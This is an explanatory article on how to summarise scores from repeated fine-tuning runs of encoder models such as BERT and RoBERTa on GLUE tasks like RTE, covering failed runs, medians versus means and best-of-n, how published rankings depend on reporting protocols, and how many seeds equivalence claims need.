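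Bui and Wang's method, which scales down the gradients of correct answers, removed the failures on RTE. Its mean of 83.6 is close to what the successful ordinary runs probably scored, so most of its 7-point gain seems to come from having no failures. The noise penalty, which had worked well for BERT, did not prevent the failures, although Bui and Wang used their own version of it. On COPA, some runs still failed with LoRA and two similar methods, all of which train fewer weights.

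Text-generating models appear less prone to outright failure on RTE. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 79.5 in Bui and Wang's ordinary runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about the same as BERT-large's when all its runs succeed. Its standard deviation was higher on BoolQ (3.9 points) and COPA (6.1).

Newer encoders can vary more across seeds than older ones. *Avey-B* (2026), which introduces an encoder of that name, compares encoders over ten seeds at the best of four learning rates for each benchmark. Among the smaller models, RoBERTa had the lowest spread overall, followed by Avey-B, ModernBERT, BERT and NeoBERT. NeoBERT, one of the newer designs, had standard deviations ranging from 0.14 to 9.48 points across 12 benchmarks. ModernBERT was unstable even on ReCoRD, which has the largest training set in SuperGLUE. The paper suggests that ModernBERT's instability comes from alternating between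 two kinds of attention (the mechanism that lets each word draw on others) and from its ability to read long texts, but it reports no experiment that isolates either feature.

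## What does the median of several runs measure?

The median of several runs estimates a typical run's score, which about half of the runs would beat if a researcher trained the model many more times. One failed run barely moves the median, which makes it attractive for small tasks such as RTE. But readers can't tell from a median how often runs fail, and the median can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning seed.

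### Median, mean and best of five

Suppose five runs of one model score 53, 69, 70, 71 and 73 on the RTE development set. The run at 53 has failed. The median is 70, the mean is 67.2 and the best of five is 73.

The most useful number depends on what the reader plans to do. Someone who will fine-tune the model once has an even chance of doing better or worse than the median. The mean suits someone who will train many copies and use them all, because it counts the failed copies in full. The best of five suits a developer who trains five copies and keeps the best. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) defend this use of the best score in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, because developers often choose a model from a pool before they deploy it.

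If the failed run had scored 68 instead, the mean would have been 70.2, and the median would still have been 70.

The gap between mean and median can be much larger in practice. Two of the five RoBERTa runs by Zhou and colleagues probably failed on RTE in the SuperGLUE setting, which would put the median about 13 points above the mean. A third failure would have lowered the median to about 53.

### How many failures the median can absorb

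The median of five comes from a successful run unless three or more runs fail. If each run fails independently with probability f, the chance of that is

10f³(1 − f)² + 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵

The table gives this chance, along with the equivalent for three and nine runs.

| Failure rate | Median of 3 fails | Median of 5 fails | Median of 9 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
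| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 48% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 45.1% |

The last row uses the failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found for BERT-large on RTE without the bias correction. At that rate, the median fails nearly half the time, and going from three runs to nine hardly helps. *Tables Describing Small-Sample Properties of the Mean, Median, Standard Deviation*, published by the National Bureau of Standards in 1963, solves the same equation for the failure rate. To keep the chance of a failed median at or below 5%, the failure rate can be at most 19% with five runs, 27% with 11 and 34% with 25.

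An even number of runs gives less protection against failed runs. The median of four is the mean of the middle two scores, so two failures pull it halfway down to the majority baseline. At a failure rate of 10%, two or more of the four runs fail 5.2% of the time, almost twice as often as the median of three fails.

Failures also lower the median slightly when most runs succeed, because they rank at the bottom and the middle run is therefore one of the weaker successful ones. If the scores of successful runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the true median of all runs is 0.6 points below that of the successful runs when 20% of runs fail, and 3.5 points below when 48% fail.

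A model that never fails and one that fails in a fifth of its runs can have nearly the same median, but the difference matters to a user who trains only once. Papers that report a median should therefore also give the number of runs and the number that failed. Five runs give only a rough idea of the failure rate, since a model that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of succeeding in all five, and one that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance.

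### The price of the median

When no runs fail, the median is less precise than the mean, because it uses the other scores only to find the middle one. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mean of five runs has a standard error of σ/√5, or about 0.45σ.

For the median of five to equal x, one run must score x, two must score lower and two higher. There are 30 ways to assign five runs to these roles. If f(x) is the probability density of a single score and F(x) is the chance of scoring below x, the density of the median is

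30 × F(x)² × (1 − F(x))² × f(x)

If scores are normally distributed, the median of five runs has a variance of 0.287σ² and so a standard error of 0.54σ. The National Bureau of Standards gives the ratio of the median's standard error to the mean's as 1.1976. When σ is 2 points, which is typical of successful RTE runs, the standard error is 1.1 points for the median and 0.9 for the mean. A researcher would need about seven runs for the median to be as precise as the mean of five.

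When some runs fail, whether the median or the mean has the smaller standard error depends on the failure rate. If 10% of runs fail and score 53, while the rest average 70 with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is about 2.0 points for the median of five runs and 2.4 for the mean. If 20% fail, the standard errors are about 4 and 3.1, so the mean has the smaller one. At that failure rate, the median comes from a successful run in 94% of experiments, and these medians have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points. In the other 6%, the median is 53, and these large errors account for most of the standard error. The median is the better choice for someone who wants to be close most of the time, but it is occasionally far off.

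### Why the best score depends on the number of runs

Best scores from different numbers of runs are not comparable, because the best score tends to rise with the number of runs even if the model stays the same. Bajgar and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. If two teams train the same model, one five times and the other ten, and the standard deviation is 2 points, the second team's best score will be about 0.75 points higher on average, which is two more right answers on RTE.

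One remedy is to estimate what the best score would have been with a smaller, agreed number of runs. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, start from the fact that the best of n runs is at most v only if all n runs are at most v. If one run has a probability F(v) of this, n independent runs have a probability of F(v)ⁿ. The researchers estimate F(v) by the share of recorded runs that scored v or less. If there are B recorded runs, sorted from the lowest score v₁ to the highest v_B, the expected best of n is

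Σ vⱼ × [(j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ], summed over j = 1 to B

For n = 1, every run has weight 1/B, so the result is the mean. As n grows, the weight shifts toward the highest scores. With five runs and n = 2, for example, the weights from lowest to highest score are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25.

Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that this estimate is too low on average for n above 1, because the formula in effect draws runs with replacement and can draw the same run twice. Their correction averages the best score over every possible set of n different runs. The table applies both formulas to the five invented scores.

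| n | Formula of 2019 | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| 2 | 70.6 | 71.4 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 73.0 |

The corrected formula isn't always preferable. At n = 5, it depends entirely on the highest of the five scores, which could be lucky. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, note that later work found neither formula more accurate in every case.

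Which model looks better can also depend on the number of runs. *Show Your Work* compared logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a neural network on film reviews, using 50 random choices of settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did with more. The settings varied as well as the seed, but the formula works for any independent trials.

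These estimates are hard to make precise. A common way to measure uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws random samples from the recorded runs, with replacement, and recalculates the result for each sample. When Tang and colleagues tested it on simulated scores, with 50 runs per sample, the 95% intervals for the expected best score of 20 runs contained the true value only about 70% of the time. The bootstrap handles maximums badly because it can never draw a run better than the best one recorded.

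Lourie and colleagues developed intervals that do have the stated reliability, and they prefer the median best score to the mean best score. Half of users who train five times and keep the best run will beat the median best score, which is the 87th percentile of single runs. They estimate that bounding the best of n at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 × n runs, or 31 runs for the best of five. Their guarantee is exact only if scores vary continuously, so it is not exact on RTE, where scores move in fixed steps and failed runs cluster near one value.

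The correlation ρ between development and test scores determines how much of the gain carries over to new examples. Bajgar and colleagues show that if both scores are normally distributed, the expected test score of the chosen model is the mean plus ρ times the usual gain. They trained an image classifier and a reading-comprehension model many times with fixed settings and found rank correlations of only 0.10 and 0.18. With a correlation of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 2 points on both sets, the best of five runs would gain 2.3 points on the development set but only 0.4 on the test set. The correlation should be much higher on tasks where runs often fail, as it was for BERT-large on MRPC.

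Zhang and colleagues found that the expected test score could fall after too many trials, and they recommend five or ten trials. They attribute the fall to overfitting the examples used for selection. The fall may also come partly from their simulation, which drew repeatedly from the same 50 runs. With many draws, the simulation nearly always selects the same run, so the expected score would fall if that run did poorly on the half of the data used for testing.

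### What more seeds cannot fix

Extra runs can't make up for a small development set. By the earlier estimates for BERT-large on RTE, the median of five runs has a standard error of about 2.4 points as a measure of accuracy on new examples. With 25 runs, the standard error is still about 2.2 points.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this kind of error directly in five experiments, two of which fine-tuned BERT on RTE and SST-2. They varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. To vary the data, they drew a new training set with replacement and tested on the examples left out of it. This caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training data caused about as much as the weights. The effect of the data was close to what one would expect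 from the size of the test set alone.

One recommendation is to vary the data split as well as the seed. This would give a better estimate of how well a model does on entailment in general, but the scores would no longer be comparable with published ones, which use GLUE's fixed development set.

Choosing settings on the development set causes a separate error. Suppose a researcher tries four learning rates, runs five seeds with each and reports the highest of the four medians. If all four rates are equally good and each median has a standard error of 1.1 points, the reported median will be about 1.1 points too high on average. Using medians doesn't prevent this error, because the researcher still picks the highest of four scores that vary by chance.

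Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, calls it risky to compare models by varying only the seed. Bethard argues that researchers who want to compare the best version of each model should choose the seed as they would choose a learning rate. To compare the models in general, they should vary all the settings, because runs that differ only in their seed are a "small biased slice" of what the model can do.

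Whether that objection matters depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who plans to use the recommended settings needs to know how the model does with them and a new seed, so varying only the seed is appropriate. Choosing the best seed is also less useful than choosing a good learning rate if the seed's advantage mostly disappears on the test set, as it did in the experiments by Bajgar and colleagues. But Bethard is right that a median at one setting is weak evidence about which model would be better after careful tuning.

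Using more fine-tuning seeds also does not remove the effect of chance in pretraining. On QQP, the original BERT scored higher than all 25 copies pretrained by Sellam and colleagues, though it was within their range on most tasks. Small differences in the training procedure may explain some of the gap on QQP.

Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap to account for uncertainty from both pretraining and the limited test data. It randomly samples the available pretraining seeds and the test examples, both with replacement, calculates the mean score, and repeats this many times. The spread of these means shows how uncertain the result is. The method requires several pretrained copies of a model, which most developers do not release.

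### Other summaries and when to use them

The interquartile mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With five runs, this means dropping roughly one score from each end, which gives 70 for the invented set. The table compares the three summaries, with standard errors for normally distributed scores. A summary counts as "affected" if at least one failed run enters the calculation as a score.

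| Summary of five runs | Standard error without failures | Failures needed to affect it | Chance at a 10% failure rate | Chance at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.45σ | 1 | 41% | 67% |
| Interquartile mean | 0.48σ | 2 | 8% | 26% |
| Median | 0.54σ | 3 | 0.9% | 6% |

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean for evaluating programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. They found that it could detect improvements with far fewer runs than the median needed. But they were comparing ways to combine scores across games, and they took the median of the games' mean scores, so their results don't show that the median is a poor summary of several runs on one task.

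Their method also doesn't transfer well to the GLUE average. They can pool the runs from all games before dropping the extremes because they first rescale the scores. Raw GLUE scores differ greatly between tasks, so dropping the extremes from pooled runs would remove most CoLA runs for being low and most SST-2 runs for being high. On GLUE, it makes more sense to take the interquartile mean within each task and then average the tasks as usual.

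Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores as a curve that gives the share of runs above each score. For the five invented runs, the curve would drop from 100% to 80% at 53 and stay there until 69. A reader could see both the failure and the typical score. With only five runs, a list of the scores gives the same information in less space.

For a small task such as RTE, it is most useful to report every score, with the median as the headline figure if failures are rare. If about half the runs fail, no single number is adequate, and it is better to report the failure rate and the mean of the successful runs separately. A user who can recognise a failed run and start again will need 1 / (1 − f) attempts on average, where f is the failure rate, or about 1.9 attempts when f is 48%. Researchers should define failure in advance, for example as a score no higher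 than the majority baseline, so that merely disappointing runs are not excluded as failures.

On large tasks, where failures are rare and scores are close to normally distributed, the mean is better than the median because it is more precise. The expected best of n runs is useful when developers will actually train several copies and keep one. Researchers should state n, use the same n for every model, and measure the chosen copy on examples that were not used to choose it.

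## How have papers reported GLUE scores, and how did that affect their rankings?

A published GLUE score may be the best of several runs, the median of several runs, or the best result of a sweep over dozens of settings. On RTE, these can differ by several points for the same model, yet papers routinely print them in one table. Leads of ten points or more are too large to be explained by these differences. Many smaller leads are doubtful, and two recent rankings reverse when we compare only scores from similar procedures.

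### The best of several restarts

Wang and colleagues trained each of their original GLUE baselines three times, but how they chose among the runs depended on the model. For a model trained jointly on all the tasks, they kept the run with the best average. For models trained separately on each task, they kept the best run for each task, which gave these models nine chances to benefit from a lucky run instead of one. If scores vary by the same standard deviation σ on all nine tasks, choosing the best run raises the development average by about 0.85σ for the separate models and 0.28σ for a joint one. The best joint model still scored highest on the test set, so its lead may be slightly understated.

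BERT's developers also kept the best of "several" BERT-large runs on each small task. *ELECTRA* (2020) describes BERT's procedure as the best of ten, which would put the chosen run's development score about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical run's. But BERT-large's 70.1 on RTE is a test score, so choosing the run with the best development score raised it little unless that run really was better.

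The same developers compared models of different sizes by their mean development-set accuracy over five restarts, which was 87.8 on MRPC for BERT-large. The first BERT paper therefore reported BERT-large scores from two protocols, and anyone who wanted to copy "the BERT score" had to choose between them.

### RoBERTa's median of five

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, reported medians instead. (They worked mainly at Facebook, and this Liu is not the one behind Microsoft's multi-task model.) Their encoder has BERT's architecture but was trained for longer on ten times as much text. For each task, they ran five seeds at each of six settings, which combined two batch sizes with three learning rates. They chose the setting with the highest median development score and reported that median.

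On RTE, their table lists 70.4 for BERT-large (195 of 277 answers correct), 83.8 for XLNet (232) and 86.6 for RoBERTa (240). Only the RoBERTa figure comes from their own runs.

Liu and colleagues credit the BERT figures to the paper that introduced BERT, but that paper has no development score for RTE, and its scores for SST-2 and MRPC differ slightly from those in their table. A more likely source is *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), which fine-tuned BERT-large with at least 20 seeds per task and reported the medians. *XLNet* (2019) cites *BAM!*, so the figures may have reached RoBERTa's table through XLNet's. If they did come from *BAM!*, BERT's 70.4 on RTE is a median of more runs than RoBERTa's 86.6.

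RoBERTa's lead of 45 answers over BERT would hold under any of these protocols, since even the best of the 625 BERT runs by Dodge and colleagues scored only 77.3. XLNet's lead over BERT is nearly as large, at 37 answers.

RoBERTa's lead of eight answers (2.8 points) over XLNet is much less certain. Liu and colleagues don't state how many runs XLNet's 83.8 represents. When no runs fail, RoBERTa-large's RTE scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which gives a median of five a standard error of 0.8. The standard error of the gap is 1.1 points if XLNet's figure is equally precise, and 1.7 if it comes from a single run. Choosing the best of six medians could also have contributed up to one point of the gap.

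RoBERTa's own development shows how far these medians can drift. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of the large model at successive stages of pretraining:

| Version | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's 16 gigabytes of text | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| 160 gigabytes | 82.7 | 89.3 |
| The same, trained three times as long | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| The same, trained five times as long | 86.6 | 90.2 |

The MNLI score rises steadily, while the RTE score falls by five correct answers and then rises by nine at the last stage. Training on ten times as much text is unlikely to have made the model worse at entailment, so the fall probably came from luck in pretraining or fine-tuning. Chance variation of that size could account for more than half of the lead over XLNet.

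### What changed on the test set

Liu and colleagues used a different procedure for the test set. They submitted ensembles of five to seven models per task, searched a somewhat wider range of settings, and treated QNLI as a comparison of candidate sentences, which makes it easier. For RTE, MRPC and STS-B, they also started training from the RoBERTa model they had already fine-tuned on MNLI. XLNet's entry was also an ensemble. The table shows RoBERTa's lead over XLNet in points under both procedures.

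| Task | Development: RoBERTa's median against XLNet's published score | Test: ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| QNLI | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| QQP | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| RTE | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| SST-2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| MRPC | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| CoLA | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| STS-B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On the development sets, RoBERTa is ahead on all eight tasks. On the test sets, it is ahead on four of them, level on CoLA, and behind on the other three and on WNLI. The official averages were 88.5 for RoBERTa and 88.4 for the other model. The development scores therefore make RoBERTa look clearly better, although the two models were about equal on the leaderboard.

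Neither comparison isolates the effect of the pretrained models. Most of the top leaderboard entries also used fine-tuning on several tasks together, while RoBERTa's did not, except for starting from a model fine-tuned on MNLI. The development-set comparison avoids this difference but relies on copied scores.

It matters for later papers whether RoBERTa's 86.6 on RTE also benefited from MNLI. According to the paper's text, only the test ensembles started from a model fine-tuned on MNLI, and the development runs used only each task's own training data, though the caption of the results table could be read otherwise. Independent results support the text. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on RTE with ten seeds and got a mean of 85.0, so a median of 86.6 at the best of six settings can be explained without MNLI.

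### Medians after 2019

Other developers adopted the median. *ALBERT* (2019) reports the median of five runs, but only for the GLUE tasks whose development scores vary a lot.

*Training ELECTRA Augmented with Multi-word Selection* raised the number of runs to 15, but it scored each GLUE run at its best evaluation during fine-tuning rather than at the end. Each of the 15 scores is therefore the highest of several, and their median is the typical peak score of a run. For SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the paper used the score at the end of training.

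Large ensembles remained normal on the leaderboard. For its test entry, *ELECTRA* fine-tuned 30 models per task and combined the ten best. It also reports a result from the single best of ten models, for comparison with BERT.

Bethard looked at how papers on language technology used seeds more generally. In June 2021, he searched an archive of the field's papers for "random seed" and "neural network", and sorted the 85 relevant articles by their main use of seeds:

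| Use | Articles | Bethard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best model | 12 | Safe |
| Building an ensemble | 13 | Safe |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 | Safe |
| One fixed seed | 24 | Risky |
| Comparing models by varying only the seed | 24 | Risky |

The risky uses make up 56% of the total, and their share did not clearly fall between 2015 and 2021. Bethard considers 56% a conservative estimate, because the search missed papers that never mention a seed, and those probably used only one. The sample is small, one person classified it, and most of the articles were not about GLUE.

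The labels "safe" and "risky" also don't measure how misleading a score is. Picking the best of several restarts, as BERT's developers did, is labeled safe, while comparing medians over five seeds is labeled risky if nothing else varies. But the median is a better guide to what a user will get from one run. Among the risky uses, a fixed seed is more worrying than a comparison over several seeds, because readers learn nothing about the spread of scores.

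### Large sweeps since 2025

Recent encoder papers have mostly gone back to reporting a maximum, now over many more runs. *Seq vs Seq*, which introduced the Ettin encoders, tried 160 settings by combining five learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at each update), two batch sizes and four numbers of epochs. It reports the best score on each task.

The four weight decays range from 0.000001 to 0.00001, and even the largest could shrink the weights by only about 0.6% over the longest RTE run. The sweep is therefore closer to 40 distinct settings, each run four times with almost no change, and the best score is partly due to chance differences between those runs.

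*ModernELECTRA*, from November 2026, follows the same protocol with a single weight decay, which leaves 40 settings. It uses only seed 42 and again reports the best score. Changing the learning rate or batch size alters the course of training, as changing the seed does, so even with one seed the 40 scores probably include much of the random variation that 40 seeds would produce. The reported score is the one that benefited most from chance, or close to it.

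The October 2026 UltraBERT paper by Park and colleagues is the exception, because on the small tasks it reports a median over four seeds, each at the best of 54 settings. On the large tasks, it uses the best of 18 settings.

### Why the order of maximum and median matters

RoBERTa's developers took the median over seeds first and then the best setting. UltraBERT's took the best setting for each seed first and then the median. The two orders sound alike but can give different answers. Suppose a researcher tries three settings with three seeds each, and all three settings are equally good:

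| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 88 | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| Setting B | 92 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Setting C | 90 | 88 | 91 | 90 |
| **Best for the seed** | **92** | **91** | **91** | **91** |

Taking the median first gives 90, which is the median score at every setting. Taking the maximum first gives 91, although a typical run at any setting scores 90. The best single run scored 92.

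Adding seeds would not remove the extra point, because each new seed contributes another best-of-three score, and the median becomes a more precise estimate of the typical best of three. If the researcher instead takes each setting's median first and then picks the highest, more seeds make those medians more accurate, and the advantage from picking shrinks towards zero.

The next table estimates how much higher the reported RTE score would be than a typical run's under each protocol. It assumes that all settings are equally good and that scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

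| Model | Settings | Seeds | Reported score | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 6 | 5 | Best of the medians | 0.7σ |
| UltraBERT | 54 | 4 | Median of the bests | 2.3σ |
| ModernELECTRA | 40 | 1 | Best run | 2.2σ |
| Ettin | 160 | Not stated | Best run | 2.7σ |

UltraBERT's median is thus about as inflated as ModernELECTRA's single-seed maximum. If Park and colleagues had taken the median first, the excess would have been about 1.2σ with the same 216 runs. The real figures are probably smaller, because many settings in a sweep are too much worse than the best to be selected. However, the table omits the inflation from selection within each run. UltraBERT's developers kept each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and RoBERTa's developers stopped each run according to its development score.

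The excess can change the models' order because it grows with σ, so taking the maximum first favours unstable models. Under UltraBERT's protocol, a model with a standard deviation of 2 points would gain about 2.3 points more than an equally good model with a standard deviation of 1. Failed runs don't show in the result, since a seed needs only one successful run among 54 to get a good score. Park and colleagues used four seeds because the small tasks are known to be unstable, but their summary hides most of that instability.

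The reported figure is useful to a developer who plans to try all 54 settings with one seed and keep the best, because that developer has an even chance of beating it on the development set. It is still too high as a forecast of the score on new examples.

### Rankings under similar procedures

When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the two Ettin encoders with their own protocol, the larger model's RTE score fell from 92.8 to 91.7, a difference of three answers out of 277. The larger model's average fell by about 0.2 points, and the smaller model's fell from 88.9 to 88.8.

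A fall of three answers is roughly what one would expect from a change of protocol and luck. The best of 160 runs should exceed UltraBERT's summary by about 0.4σ, or 0.6 points on RTE if σ is 1.5. The ranking does not change, but the larger UltraBERT model's lead over Ettin grows from three answers to six on RTE, and from 0.2 points to 0.4 on the average. Park and colleagues printed Ettin's published scores in their main comparison, which made their own model look slightly worse than it did under equal treatment.

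The comparison with RoBERTa is less even. UltraBERT's developers started RTE, MRPC and STS-B from a model fine-tuned on MNLI, citing RoBERTa as their precedent. But the RoBERTa scores in their table are the development medians, which did not have that start. The smaller UltraBERT model, with 152 million parameters, averages 89.5 against 88.9 for RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million:

| Task | UltraBERT started from MNLI | UltraBERT, 152 million | RoBERTa-large | Difference |
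|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Yes | 91.0 | 86.6 | 4.4 |
| MRPC | Yes | 93.6 | 90.9 | 2.7 |
| STS-B | Yes | 93.1 | 92.4 | 0.7 |
| QQP | No | 92.2 | 92.2 | 0.0 |
| SST-2 | No | 96.3 | 96.4 | −0.1 |
| MNLI | – | 90.0 | 90.2 | −0.2 |
| QNLI | No | 94.5 | 94.7 | −0.2 |
| CoLA | No | 65.2 | 68.0 | −2.8 |

The smaller UltraBERT leads RoBERTa-large only on the three tasks where it had extra training on MNLI. On the other five, it averages 87.6 and RoBERTa-large averages 88.3. The smaller UltraBERT may still be the better model for its size, but its overall GLUE lead probably comes from the extra training. The larger UltraBERT, with 380 million parameters, averages 89.4 on those five tasks, so its lead over RoBERTa-large does not depend on the MNLI training.

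*ModernELECTRA* has stronger evidence for its English model, which got 229 RTE answers right, compared with 207 for the Ettin encoder of similar size. Both models started RTE from MNLI training, and Ettin had the advantage of more runs in its sweep. Luck within the sweeps is unlikely to explain a lead of 22 answers. The paper's average lead of 2.5 points may be slightly inflated, because it scores its own models on MRPC by the mean of accuracy and F1. If Ettin's MRPC score is accuracy alone, this adds about 0.2 points to the average lead.

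The same paper's ranking of multilingual models does not hold up. It copies its rivals' scores from *MMBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025), whose table covers the usual eight GLUE tasks. In all eight rows of that table, the reported average is 0.4 to 1.1 points lower than the plain mean of the task scores, so Marone and colleagues must have calculated it another way. For example, *MMBERT* reports an average of 84.7 for its smaller model, mmBERT-small, but the plain mean is 85.6.

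*ModernELECTRA* repeats the 84.7 for mmBERT-small and ranks its own multilingual model higher, with a plain mean of 85.1. When both averages are plain means, mmBERT-small leads by half a point. Its lead is probably larger than that because of how QQP was scored. Marone and colleagues give ModernBERT-base 89.4 on that task, while other papers give it 92.1, which suggests that they reported F1 and the others accuracy. A correction of that size would add about 0.3 points to mmBERT-small's average. The multilingual ModernELECTRA model still trails by less than a point, which is a good result for a model with fewer than half as many parameters.

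## When do medians support the claim that two models are equally good?

Close medians show that two models are equally good only if the researcher has decided how large a difference would matter and has run enough seeds to rule out a difference that large. On a task such as QQP, where scores hardly vary between seeds, five seeds per model can be enough. On RTE, five seeds usually aren't enough to show even that the models are within two points of each other.

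Researchers often make this claim when they have made a model smaller, faster or cheaper to train and want to show that it still performs as well. Suppose they fine-tune the new model and the original with five seeds each and get RTE medians of 70.0 and 70.4. The medians differ by only one answer, so they report that the new model "matches" its baseline. That may well be true. But if scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the new model were really two points worse, its median would still fall within half a point of the baseline's, or exceed it, about one time in five.

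### Failing to find a difference

Researchers sometimes support this claim with a significance test. The test calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. If the p-value is below 5%, researchers reject equality. If it is higher, they fail to reject equality, but as *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) points out, that does not prove the models equivalent.

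The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With five seeds per model and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the power to detect a true one-point gap on RTE is less than 10%, so more than nine in ten such experiments would find no significant difference even though one model is better. Running fewer seeds makes this outcome more likely, so a less careful experiment would more often appear to show that the models are equally good.

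### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test requires evidence that two models are about equally good. The researcher first states a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that |Δ| ≥ δ, where Δ is the true difference between the models. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to show that Δ is above −δ and another to show that it is below +δ, and can claim parity only if both succeed.

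The usual way to do this is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies between −δ and +δ. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) states that this check always gives the same verdict as the two one-sided tests. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, and the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once. The paper recommends publishing the interval next to the margin so readers can see which model is probably ahead and whether a stricter margin would change the verdict.

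Two models can be equivalent in this sense and still differ. In the audio study, people rated a small model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The equivalence margin was 0.25 points, and the interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval excludes zero, so the models probably do differ, but by too little to matter by the study's own standard. With a margin of 0.2, they would not have counted as equivalent.

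Whether two models count as equivalent can depend heavily on the margin, so researchers should choose it before they see the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their loss. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. The study also included a design that was expected to differ, and the test separated it from the rest, so the measurements were precise enough to detect a difference of about 0.03.

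A margin can come from an earlier measurement. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin at twice a tolerance it had measured in its own data. On RTE, one point is fewer than three of the 277 development examples, so a one-point margin is very strict for such a noisy task. A user who would need only half as much computing might reasonably accept a loss of two points.

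### How many seeds RTE needs

Suppose each model has five runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is what Zhang and colleagues measured for BERT-large after ordinary three-epoch training. The standard error of the difference between the means is

2.5 × √(2/5) = 1.6 points

The standard error of the difference in medians is 1.9 points, larger than for means because medians are less precise when scores are normally distributed. With so few runs, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain, so a 90% interval for the difference in means extends 1.86 standard errors, or 2.9 points, each way. Even if the observed difference is zero, the researcher can claim that the models are equal within three points but not within two. The interval for medians is wider.

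With more seeds, the interval extends about 1.645 standard errors each way. To fit it inside a margin of δ when the observed difference is zero, each model needs

n = 2 × (1.645 × σ / δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation. For σ = 2.5 and δ = 1, this gives 34 seeds per model.

But 34 seeds are too few, because the observed difference will almost never be exactly zero, even if the models are equal. For an 80% chance of demonstrating equality when it is real, the 1.645 in the formula becomes 1.645 + 1.28, which gives 107 seeds. Detecting a true one-point gap with 80% power takes about 98 seeds, because the multiplier is then 1.96 + 0.84.

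| Standard deviation | Margin or gap | Seeds if the observed difference is zero | Seeds for an 80% chance of showing equality | Seeds for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (RTE) | 1 point | 34 | 107 | 98 |
| 2.5 (RTE) | 2 points | 8 | 27 | 25 |
| 0.3 (a large task) | 0.2 points | 12 | 39 | 35 |
| 0.3 (a large task) | 0.1 points | 49 | 154 | 141 |

These numbers are per model, apply to means, and treat the standard deviation as known. A researcher who has to estimate it needs one or two more runs per model. With medians and normally distributed scores, each number rises by more than half, so 34 becomes 53 and 98 becomes 154.

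On a large task with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, five seeds per model give an interval of 0.35 points each way around the observed difference. If the means agree, that interval is narrow enough to claim equality within one point, or even within half a point. It is too wide to claim equality within the smaller margins that now separate competing encoders. Showing equality within 0.1 points on such a task takes more seeds than showing it within one point on RTE.

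A researcher who only wants to show that a cheaper model is not worse by more than the margin can drop one of the two tests. With a one-point margin on RTE, this lowers the number of seeds needed from 107 to 77. Reducing the spread helps much more. Zhang and colleagues reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 by training for longer and reinitialising the top layers. With that standard deviation, 29 seeds would give an 80% chance of showing that two models are equal within one point.

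### When a failed run hides parity

The opposite mistake is to infer a difference between models from one bad run. Suppose the new model has the RTE scores from the earlier example (53, 69, 70, 71 and 73), and the baseline scores 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72. Judged by the means, the new model seems almost three points worse. The failed run also widens the 90% interval for the difference in means to nearly eight points each way, which is too wide to support a useful claim that the models are equally good. Yet both medians are 70, and the new model's four successful runs look like the baseline's.

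The median is the better summary here, but it doesn't prove that typical runs are equal. A model's true median lies between the lowest and highest of five runs unless all five fall on the same side of it, which happens 2 times in 32. The range of the five runs is therefore a 94% confidence interval for the true median, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the new model, that interval is 53 to 73.

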